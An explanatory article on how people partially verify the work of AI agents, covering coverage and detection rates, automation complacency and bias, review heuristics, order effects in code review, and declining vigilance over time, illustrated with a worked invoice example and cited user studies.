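# Partial verification of automated work: how people check some steps and trust the rest

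## What it means to check part of an automated task

Partial verification means checking some steps of an automated task and accepting the rest unchecked. It arises wherever software carries out a multi-step task for a person who remains responsible for the result. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out plain-language requests on its own, for instance by operating a web browser or editing files. Psychologists who study how people supervise automation have terms for much of this, though many of those terms come from research on aircraft cockpits and industrial plants.

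In one example, an agent copies 40 invoices into a spreadsheet, one per row, adds up the amounts and prepares to send the total to the accounts office. The user first compares the first five invoices with the first five rows. The suppliers, dates and amounts all match, so she approves the whole task. But in row 31, which she has not checked, the agent has entered an amount in Swedish kronor as euros. A krona is worth roughly a tenth of a euro, so the total sent to the accounts office is too high.

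### The basic terms

A step is one action or intermediate result that a person could inspect by itself. In the example, each row counts as a step. Coverage is the share of a task's steps that the person inspects, here five rows of 40, or 12.5%. This figure depends on how finely the task is divided, which is partly a matter of choice. If each row has four cells (supplier, date, amount, currency) and the user compared all but the currency in each of five rows, she covered 15 of 160 cells, about 9%, and none of the currency cells.

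The per-step error rate is the probability that the system gets a given step wrong. The detection rate is the probability that a person who inspects a wrong step notices the error. It is separate from coverage because a person can inspect a wrong step and still miss the error. If the user had opened invoice 31 and compared only the amounts, the digits would have matched and the user would have missed the error. For an error that is equally likely to be in any row, the chance of catching it is coverage multiplied by the detection rate. With coverage of 12.5% and an assumed detection rate of 80%, that chance is 10%. Inspecting all 40 rows would raise it only to 80%.

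Users usually see an agent's work through a trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use the word for the information that an agent system displays about its progress, such as planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries, citations and screenshots. The trace can differ from what the agent did. In one of their sessions, a participant had an agent order a pizza through Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that use the web. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The invoice user's check was better in this respect because she looked at the invoices themselves.

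Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that the system will do well, and reliance is acting on its output, with or without that belief. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats trust as an attitude, separate from the behaviour that may follow from it. A clerk with ten minutes to a deadline may send a total she partly doubts, which is reliance without much trust. Her colleague may think the agent excellent and still type in the figures by hand because the firm requires it. Kohn and colleagues add that trust becomes relevant only where the person is uncertain how the system will perform and has something at risk; otherwise, certainty and control take its place. On that account, a user who checks five of 40 rows has something close to certainty about those five and trust, or perhaps only reliance, for the other 35.

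### Batches and chains

The 40 rows form a batch, a task made of similar items that do not depend on one another. A mistake in row 31 does not affect row 32, and whoever finds it can correct it without changing the other rows.

Other tasks, such as booking a trip, form a chain in which each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose an agent looks up the dates of a conference, works out how many nights the traveller needs, enters a departure date, and then buys a flight, reserves a hotel and orders a car from the airport. If the agent enters the wrong date at step 3, the flight, hotel and car will all be for the wrong day, even though it booked each one correctly for the date it had. A user who checks that the hotel booking matches the flight learns only that those two steps agree. She has to go back to the conference programme to find the error.

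METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes much the same distinction when it decides what counts as a long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could solve the problems at once. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this standard, the invoice job is a short task done 40 times, and adding more invoices would not make it a long one.

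Real work often mixes the two forms. The invoice job is a batch up to its last row, but the total depends on every row. An error in one row therefore carries into the total, which is the only number the accounts office and anyone else downstream will read.

### Why people rarely inspect everything

People check only some steps because checking all of them takes too much time and effort. A user who compares every invoice with every row repeats much of the work she handed over. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given cumbersome explanations either put less effort into verifying or spent longer on it than the task itself would have taken. Their own first study had only twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Eight wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back later. Nine complained that the text, screenshots and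 plans they then had to review could be verbose, repetitive or hard to connect to a meaningful unit of work.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relies on The Information for the headline result that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

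A horizon of a work week describes tasks that would take a person a week, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. That speed is useful, but the person checking can receive several days of human work in one afternoon, and she still reads at her own speed. Checking is still necessary when the horizon is long, because at the 50% horizon the agent is, by definition, as likely to fail as to succeed.

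Such horizons may also not carry over to office work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained tasks that a computer can score. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. An agent that reads scanned invoices and clicks through a spreadsheet may be closer to that kind of work than to programming. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data on real internal tasks, Naam finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment. METR usually uses a less strict 50% standard, which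 explains part of the gap, but the benchmark-based estimates that Naam cites at 80% are still 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

If Naam is right, people have more errors to find but no more time to find them. They still delegate the longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 46% for agents working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The failures are not always obvious. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article on the same findings, describes assignments that appear finished but contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

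One person can be responsible for a large volume of automated work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. A workday here is eight hours of continuous operation, so each researcher has nearly 46 hours of agent activity to answer for every day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. These are exceptionally heavy users at a company that builds the agents. The office user with 40 invoices, by contrast, could inspect them all in part of a morning, but she stops at five because checking the other 35 seems unlikely to be worth the time.

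### Complacency, bias, approval and sampling

"Partial verification" is a neutral description of what a person inspected, while "automation complacency" is a criticism. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that definitions of complacency generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. Suppose a firm tells its clerks to check ten rows in every 40. A clerk who is checking only two after some quiet months, and so misses a wrong row, is complacent. If the firm had asked for two rows, the clerk would have been following instructions, even though they did the same checks and missed the same error.

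Whether an operator counts as complacent depends heavily on the standard used, and researchers disagree about where that standard should come from. Some infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because a supposed outcome of complacency then helps to define it. Others compare the operator's monitoring with an "optimal" rate, which someone must first work out. Merritt and colleagues also cite the argument that it may be rational to attend less to a very reliable system when other work is waiting.

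In automation bias, a person follows a system's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence herself. Suppose the user does open invoice 31. She sees the abbreviation for kronor beside the amount and euros in the spreadsheet, but assumes the agent had a good reason for the difference. Higher coverage would not have helped, because she inspected the step and saw the contrary evidence. Merritt and colleagues list a related failure, errors of commission, which include overreliance on a flawed system.

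Approving an action means permitting it, whether or not the person has verified it. Magentic-UI requires the user's approval before the agent does something irreversible, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of paying for museum tickets. A user can approve the payment without looking at the date on the tickets. She can also check the date, find it correct, and refuse because the tickets cost too much. The invoice user approved 40 rows with one click after comparing five of them with their invoices.

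Planned sampling is a form of partial verification in which the person decides in advance how many steps to inspect, how to select them and what to do on finding an error. An auditor might draw eight of the 40 rows at random and recheck every row if any of the eight is wrong. Row 31 then has a one-in-five chance of being inspected, whereas it had none when the user started at the top and stopped after five rows.

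### The reasoning behind trusting the rest

Few people spell out why five good rows should justify sending a total based on 40. If someone asked the user to defend it, she might offer an argument like this:

1. The steps I inspected looked right.
2. If one of them had been wrong, I would have noticed.
3. The agent produced the other steps in the same way, and they are no harder.
4. So the other steps are probably right.
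5. The risk that remains is acceptable.

From (4) and (5) she concludes that she may approve all of the work. This is ordinary inductive reasoning, and anyone who delegates work without redoing it must reason in a similar way. But it can fail at several points, and a user who feels sure of one premise may not notice that she has assumed another.

Premise (1) is about how things appeared to her, and it is usually true. How strong it is as evidence depends on what she compared the steps with. For example, a row that matches its invoice is better evidence than a row that matches the agent's own summary of the invoice.

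The step from "looked right" to "was right" depends on premise (2). This premise is a claim about the user's detection rate, and experiments on people who look straight at errors cast some doubt on it. The rate may also differ between kinds of error. She might be very good at spotting a wrong digit but poor at spotting a wrong currency, and if the first five invoices were all in euros, checking them gave her no chance to find out.

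Premise (3) extends the conclusion from the inspected steps to the others, and this is where the user's reasoning failed. The agent may well have followed one procedure throughout, but invoice 31 was harder because it alone needed a conversion. The fact that the same agent did all the work only weakly supports the premise. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and at 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On software tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If errors are concentrated in the hard items like this, checking a run of easy ones reveals little about the hard ones, though separate experiments have examined how much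 early steps do show. In a chain, the premise is doubtful from the start because the steps are different operations, such as looking up a date and buying a flight.

Line (4) is ambiguous. "The other steps are probably right" may mean that each of them is probably right, or that all of them are. If the error rate is 2% per step and errors occur independently, each unseen row has a 98% chance of being right, but the chance that all 35 are right is 0.98^35, or about 49%. The user would be correct to trust any single row, even though the spreadsheet is slightly more likely than not to contain an error. She needs every row to be right for the total to be correct, unless two errors happen to cancel.

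Premise (5) is a judgement about stakes, and no number of correct rows can establish it. How much checking is enough depends on how much harm an error would do, how much work further checking would take, and whether anyone could still correct the error afterwards. A wrong row in a draft budget may be harmless, while the same row in a payment run could send money that is hard to recover. In the invoice example, one person accepts the risk but the accounts office bears most of it. The office receives a single total and has no invoices to compare it with.

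## Which steps people choose to check

The invoice user compared the first five rows because they were at the top of the sheet. In the same time, she could have looked at the total, counted the rows, scanned for strange amounts or opened the largest invoices. These checks could catch different errors, though any one of them would leave most of the work unseen.

The choices are easier to compare if the agent has made four mistakes instead of one. Suppose that in row 3 it swapped two digits, entering €540 as €450. In row 18 it left out a decimal point and turned €1,200.00 into €120,000. In row 31 it entered 4,800 kronor, worth about €480, as €4,800. It also skipped invoice 37, for €700, so the sheet has only 39 rows. The agent's total is €182,330, while the correct total is €60,000, roughly what the firm spends every month.

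### Looking only at the result

Many people start by checking the finished work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents are permitted to do, 52.3% of survey respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found that they rarely watched an agent while it was running. Most of what the developers said about oversight concerned reviewing the output afterwards.

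The invoice user expects a total of about €60,000, so when she sees €182,330 she knows something is wrong, though not where. If she finds and corrects row 18, the total drops to €63,530. That could be an ordinary month, so she has no further reason to look, but the kronor, the swapped digits and the missing invoice are all still there, partly offsetting one another. Looking at the result works only when the person has an expectation and the errors are large enough to conflict with it.

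Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people checking the work of AI agents in a formative study for a later design. Each participant completed five tasks, spread across three existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). The tasks were to plan a trip, fill a shopping cart with pizza ingredients, turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it to a reimbursement office, edit an image, and play the cooking game Overcooked. Participants thought aloud as they judged the work and looked for errors.

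They typically compared the final screenshot with what they had expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history by reading down the list of actions or dragging through the screenshots. Then they went back to the first step and read forward until they found the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. They followed much the same sequence with all three interfaces, although each presented the history quite differently.

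Zhou and colleagues told participants to check every step in the first task and to confirm only at the end in the other four, so the study cannot show that people left to themselves would look at the result first. It is better evidence that people go back and read from step 1 when the final screen looks wrong. If the screen looks right, they leave the earlier steps unread. In the invoice task, this means that a user who confirms only at the end doesn't see the spreadsheet until after the agent has emailed it.

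Zhou and colleagues also describe three exceptions. Sometimes participants could not tell whether the result was wrong, for instance when the agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. One participant, who knew Overcooked well, saw the soup on the wrong pad and went straight to the serving phase without reviewing the cooking. When an error was minor and unlikely to affect later steps, people preferred to download the file and fix it themselves. Seven of the eight participants disliked confirming only at the end, though one would rather do a task by hand than check every step. The researchers then modeled and tested when an agent should pause for confirmation.

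People judge a result more reliably when they compare it with something else than when they look at it alone. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 regular users of agents a series of completed runs, each containing an error, and used screen recordings to code what they looked at before judging whether the task had succeeded. In half the sessions, participants could also open a graph of the steps the agent had taken. Without the graph, those who inspected only the output judged correctly in one case out of ten, while those who compared sources, such as the original request and the output, were right in six out of ten. Across all 46 sessions, participants compared sources in 23 and judged correctly in 17 of those.

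Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to compare and to succeed. Still, one would expect this difference given the errors involved. For example, one agent had followed a request that omitted a third spreadsheet tab, so its output looked complete to anyone who did not go back to the original assignment.

### Checking what is easy to check

Some checks take seconds. The invoice user can count the rows, find 39 instead of 40, and discover that an invoice is missing. She would have missed this if she had only compared each row with its invoice, because every row in the sheet has one. But she can't find the other three mistakes by counting, because they are in the contents of the rows.

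One participant in Wu and colleagues' study relied on such a count. The agent had to screen three CVs for a job that required candidates to be based in Europe, and it had accepted a fictional location as European. The participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the sheet, one of them marked as a fit, and assumed the task had worked. Another participant did not check a final sheet because it was long. How easy an output is to check therefore depends on its layout, which has no particular connection with where the agent went wrong.

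The easiest check is a quick look. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) classifies what ten biologists did with the results an AI system gave them. It counts 104 glances, meaning brief looks without any manipulation or comparison, and all ten participants made some. Participants proceeded without inspecting an available result in only four cases. Coverage for these users would be high if it meant only having seen each result, but much of the inspection was slight.

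### Plans, tests and other stand-ins

The problem is harder for developers, because agents can write more code than anyone wants to read. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four rules of thumb their interviewees used to review finished work. Each lets reviewers replace a laborious inspection with an easier one or skip it.

Several developers judged the work by the agent's plan. One reads the plan, objects to anything that looks wrong, and does not care what the agent does in between. This saves a lot of reading if the agent does what it described. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, the most common agent error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In the travel task, the activity list recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. That error was in a record of the work rather than a plan, but someone who reads either one instead of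 checking the work will miss this kind of mismatch.

An agent can also have a correct plan but skip a necessary step when carrying it out. In another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It opened the existing reviews, as a sensible plan would require, but added everything without using them to filter out the old ones. None of the five participants without the graph caught this, and only two of the six with it did. Likewise, the invoice agent's plan might include converting foreign currencies even though row 31 is wrong.

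The developers also took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. One interviewee found it easier to review test results than to read the code. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made them capture exactly what the product should do. That condition is hard to meet, because a test covers only the cases its author thought of.

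*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not expose. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

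Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In only six of the 43 failures did they accept the passing checks without checking further. In 23 others, they ran generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a plausible risk that was not the actual problem. So in 34 of the 43 failures, participants never ran a check that could have exposed the defect. In the remaining nine, they had revealing evidence but misread it or failed to repair the code. These results show that extra checks are of little use if they all examine the same safe cases. The experiment cannot measure how often passing tests mislead people in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the defects to pass the supplied checks.

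Students describe a similar stopping point. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 294 students at a Chinese university and interviewed 11 for *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*. Students who agreed more strongly that AI-written code could go into a project once it passed its tests also reported less line-by-line reading. One interviewee had a program that gave the correct output but had faulty internal logic, and discovered the fault only by going through all the code. These self-reports are weaker evidence of behaviour than Dissanayake and colleagues' logs.

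Skimming is the third substitute Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. One developer looks over the names and inputs of the functions an agent has written and asks whether each is needed. Another makes spot checks for important files the agent has overlooked. Both checks suit errors visible in an outline. The CV case is different because the outline was complete and the mistake was accepting one location. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

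Finally, some developers trusted the agent when the material was unfamiliar, which is when they were least able to tell whether it was right. One admitted having to trust the model about software libraries they had never used. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". But a newcomer to Go was poorly placed to recognise a wrong line. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is unsurprising.

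One interviewee tried to reduce that risk by giving the same prompt to two agents and trusting a report more when they agreed. This can expose a mistake by one agent, but it would not help in another of Wu and colleagues' cases, where the prompt itself mixed up which articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Two agents that followed that prompt faithfully would agree on the wrong result. Still, ten of Li and colleagues' 11 interviewees described asking an AI model to do the checking, while five described checks they had carried out themselves.

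Dhanorkar and colleagues defend all four rules as "necessary adaptations" rather than "lazy shortcuts". Agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow everything, so people look for supervision that is good enough. At first, one of the researchers saw the rules as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by going back to what the interviewees said about their motives.

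The defence persuasively explains why people need some rule. But people's reasons for using a particular rule cannot show that it catches enough errors, and the interviews did not measure how many errors the developers missed. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not settle which rules deserve support and which carry risks that someone must reduce. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks, where a quick look is less dangerous than after hours of agent work.

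### Checking what looks odd

If the invoice user scanned the amounts, she would quickly notice row 18, where €120,000 appears among bills of a few hundred or a few thousand euros. She could find that error faster this way than by opening invoices in order. The €4,800 in row 31 stands out no more than a correct bill of the same size, and the €450 in row 3 stands out even less. She also wouldn't notice a missing invoice unless she remembered that it should be there.

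People use signs of trouble to decide when to look as well as where. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees became suspicious when an agent ran for unusually long or needed unusually many exchanges. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts in 12 interviews before their experiment. One person looked through little of what an agent was doing unless it was not working. Another started checking harder after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

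This is an efficient way to supervise a system whose failures are easy to see, but it works poorly when they are hidden. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment included both kinds of failure. When the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem, participants readily recognised that the code was faulty. The hidden defects came with a passing result and plausible-looking code, and most of them remained.

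What looks odd also depends on who is checking. The Overcooked player in Zhou and colleagues' study could go directly from the misplaced soup to the phase that contained the error because they knew how the game should proceed. Similarly, an accounts clerk who knows that one supplier is Swedish might stop at row 31 because a bill in euros from that firm would be unusual. A colleague who doesn't know this could read the same column without noticing anything unusual.

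### Checking what would be costly if wrong

If the invoice user opens the invoices behind the five largest amounts, she will find row 18 and very probably row 31, since €4,800 is more than three times the average bill. She still has to compare the currency as well as the digits. Of the rules considered here, this one catches the most error by value, because rows 18 and 31 account for nearly all of the error in the total. It doesn't catch the other two mistakes, which are the swapped digits in row 3, a €90 error, and the missing invoice.

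Part of that success is luck, because both large errors made the recorded amount too high, which moved the row up her list. If the agent had dropped a zero from a €9,000 bill, it would have entered €900, and the row would have fallen well below the five she opened. To catch such errors, she would have to rank the invoices themselves instead of the agent's entries.

Good evidence shows that people adjust their checking to the stakes, but most of it concerns whole tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees let agents run almost freely on prototypes, but one of the same developers read and approved every line of serious software that other systems depended on. All 11 of Li and colleagues' student interviewees varied their checking with the purpose of the task. Some wrote algorithm exercises by hand but checked only whether low-stakes code ran. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues'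 experiment said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, which is a reason for caution about that study's miss rates.

There is less evidence about how people identify the steps within one task where a mistake would be serious. When *Let the Agent Do It?* asked interviewees what they would watch more closely, they named the installation of outside software, the resources an agent had accessed, audit logs and intermediate steps. Serious mistakes could plausibly occur in the first two, but the interviewees were only saying what they intended to do.

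In a chain of steps, the step with the most at stake may also not be the one that contains the error. The traveller in the earlier example would naturally check the flight purchase closely, because that is when she pays, but she would not find the wrong date unless she went back to the conference programme.

### Starting at the beginning

The invoice user compared only the first five rows, which contain one of the four mistakes, the swapped digits in row 3. Starting at the top is practical because she doesn't need to predict where errors are likely, can work straight down the pile of invoices, and can stop at any moment. But she can find only the errors in the rows she reaches, and an invoice's position in the pile usually has little to do with how hard it was to copy.

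The best evidence on how a step's position affects checking comes from code review, in which programmers inspect a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared project. The usual tools list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) draws on 219,476 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, from 138 Java projects. Of these pull requests, 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files shown later tended to receive fewer comments, with a correlation of about −0.20 between position and number of comments. The relationship held after controlling for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

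Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer may flag a repeated problem once, where it first appears. Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, asking 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change made up of five short files. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers randomized which of these two files each participant saw first.

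One defect was in a discount rule that, according to the documentation, should have given 10% off to customers at membership level 2, but the code gave the discount only above that level. Of the 56 participants who saw this file first, 34 (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it last. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into the next case and charge the wrong shipping cost. Of the 50 participants who saw that file first, 26 (52%) found the defect, compared with 24 of the 56 (43%) who saw it last, a difference small enough to be chance.

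Fregnan and colleagues suggest that finding the two defects took different kinds of effort. Someone used to looking for missing break statements can spot one as a pattern. To find the discount error, a reviewer had to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagreed. If that explanation is right, the kronor in row 31 are the kind of error that people are more likely to miss when it comes late, because the user can find it only by comparing the row with its invoice.

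Participants kept the last file on their screens for an average of 6.09 minutes, compared with 8.58 for the first, so they had not simply skipped it. People can therefore inspect late items less thoroughly as well as less often, which would lower both the detection rate and coverage. Yet 77 of the 106 participants denied that position had influenced whether they found the discount error.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a larger study of past changes to active projects, found a much weaker association with position. Across 330,343 pull requests, the next change to a file included a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, and the overall correlation with position was only 0.022. The measure is crude because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' notes and relies on the assumption that the previous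 review missed something. Alphabetical order may also place certain kinds of file late, and only large changes have a thirtieth file. The small difference is consistent with poorer review of later files but does not prove that it occurred.

Reviewers do not always check files in the order listed. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often starting with the largest changes or with files related to the change description. Some people evidently choose the order by judging how important each file is.

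All of this research concerns code written by people. The findings should apply fairly directly to code written by agents, which developers often review in the same tools and order. They apply less well to the trace of an agent that books a trip or fills in a spreadsheet. Files in a code change can appear in any order, but the steps in a trace happen in sequence and may depend on one another. The last item in a trace is also often the result, which many users look at first, so they may be most likely to neglect the steps in the middle.

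There is little direct evidence that people inspect an agent's first few steps and then accept the rest. The closest observation comes from *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), in which participants often checked intermediate results early in a session and checked less in the second half. But people who check more early in a session may still open steps from any part of a task, so this doesn't show that they favour the first steps. The newer studies that record behaviour were designed to answer other questions. Wu and colleagues coded which sources of evidence people consulted, such as the output or the graph, but not whether the steps they opened came early or late. Dissanayake and colleagues logged edits, test runs and eye movements, but each task asked for a single function, so participants had no long series of similar items to choose from. A direct test would give people a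 batch such as the 40 invoices, let them stop when they liked, and record which rows they opened.

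## How checking declines and trust grows during use

Suppose the invoice user gives the agent 40 new invoices every month. In January she compares every row with its invoice and finds no mistakes. By March she compares 20 rows, and by June she looks at the first five and approves the rest. Similarly, one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about examining a system's work at first, then stopping after learning that it was doing a good job.

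A user may check less over time for at least four reasons. She may have learned that the agent is reliable, she may be tired, she may be in a hurry to finish, or she may have generalised from the parts she checked to parts she never looked at. These reasons call for different remedies. A break would help a tired user, for example, but not one who has concluded that the agent doesn't make mistakes.

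### Four reasons for checking less

If the user has learned that the agent is reliable, how much she checks should depend on its record. Each correct row is some evidence that the next will be correct, so she expects each further check to be less likely to find an error. A holiday should make no difference, because she will still remember the record. She should check more after finding an error, and after the software company replaces the model behind the agent, since the record describes the old model's work.

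If fatigue is the cause, her checking should fall within a single sitting and recover after a rest, and her opinion of the agent need not change. Psychologists study this kind of decline with vigilance tasks, in which people watch for occasional signals and tend to miss more of them as time passes. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) concludes that people miss more signals because watching takes effort and they can sustain only so much of it, not because they become mindless and withdraw their effort. The conclusion is based on the mental workload and stress that people reported. If this is right, telling a tired checker to concentrate is unlikely to help for long.

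Hurry depends on how much time is left rather than how much has passed, so a user with ten minutes to a deadline will probably check little even if she has just started work, and will probably go back to checking when she has a free afternoon. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described accepting lower quality when rushing because the work had to get done. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, and 22 of them said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. People who expected the system to save them more time were more willing to do so, with a modest correlation of 0.30. The trial was too short for a long record of correct results to explain their willingness. But these were statements of intention, and people who expect to save time aren't necessarily short of it.

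Generalisation differs from the other three because it affects steps the user has never inspected. If she finds the suppliers and amounts correct, she may stop worrying about the currencies too. Taking a break should not change this, but an error in one part should make her suspicious of the others, including parts that work perfectly.

Two of these causes, fatigue and hurry, can reduce checking without any change in trust. So if a user's trust rises while her checking falls, the rise in trust may not have caused the fall in checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check less the more they trust, because earlier work had not tested it directly in everyday chatbot use. It suggests that recent errors and situational cues may affect reliance more than a stable attitude does. However, Merritt and colleagues cite research on older automation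 in which people who trusted a system more also monitored it less effectively.

### Two hours of planning with agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* gives the most direct report of declining checks during work with AI agents. Thirteen volunteers at an industry research lab each worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books or the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. For each question, they received a plan that could contain errors and that divided the work among agents for coding, mathematics, web search and commonsense reasoning. They repaired the plan, ran it and gave a final answer. Each person took between 70 and 171 minutes to complete the study.

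Early on, participants often recalculated numbers by hand or opened the outputs of intermediate steps. In the second half, they did this less and more often accepted an output because it looked plausible. The researchers also report that trust in the system's AI-assisted editing rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, and they call this combination a "trust-fatigue paradox".

The two trust ratings measure different things. Before starting, participants rated how much they trusted language models to generate accurate information, with an average of 3.62. Later they rated how much they had trusted two editing functions to make appropriate changes, with an average of 5.54. One function merges several steps of a plan into one, and the other splits a step into several. A person can doubt what a language model says about basketball and still trust it to split a step in two, especially when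 the new steps appear on the screen immediately. The gap between the ratings could therefore have existed before anyone began work.

The timing of the ratings is also a problem. Participants used the full system for half of the questions and a simpler version for the other half, and they rated the editing functions right after using the full system. Seven of the 13 used the full system first, so they gave their ratings with four questions left. To show that trust grew while checking fell, the researchers would have had to ask for these ratings at least twice.

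The decline in checking is more believable, but the researchers only noticed it while observing the sessions. They did not measure it as a rate or report how many intermediate results people opened in each half. They attribute it to fatigue and to participants rushing to finish, and say people also skipped checks when a change seemed low-risk. Each of these would produce the same decline late in a long session. Each half also contained one question from each matched pair, so participants may have needed fewer checks the second time because they had just solved a similar problem. If participants had done the second half on another day, with plenty of time, a continued decline would have been harder to blame on fatigue or hurry.

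*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two measurements that could make such observations more exact: whether a user disagrees with the agent less often over time, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Counting disagreements can mislead, because they also become rarer when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance when the automation will fail, as psychologists did in the early 1990s.

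### Automation that behaves the same way all the time

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and supervised four gauges. An automated system monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

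Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the automation had constant reliability, catching either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block or nine (56.25%) in every block. For the others it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions.

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more of the failures in each of the next 11 blocks. After the fourth block it caught over 80%, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In their 1993 journal article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that detection was substantially worse under constant reliability after about 20 minutes. They describe this as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance.

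Fatigue can't explain the difference, because both groups worked for the same time on the same three tasks and only one did badly. The difference also remained after breaks, in the first block of each new session.

Simple learning about reliability doesn't explain it either. If people had adjusted their monitoring to the number of failures, those whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block should have watched the gauges much more closely than those whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between these subgroups. The subgroups were small, so they could have overlooked a moderate difference, and Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people did catch more failures when the automation was less reliable. But learning about reliability still doesn't explain the difference from the variable group. That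 group's automation caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, so the people whose automation always caught 56% had a stronger reason to watch it.

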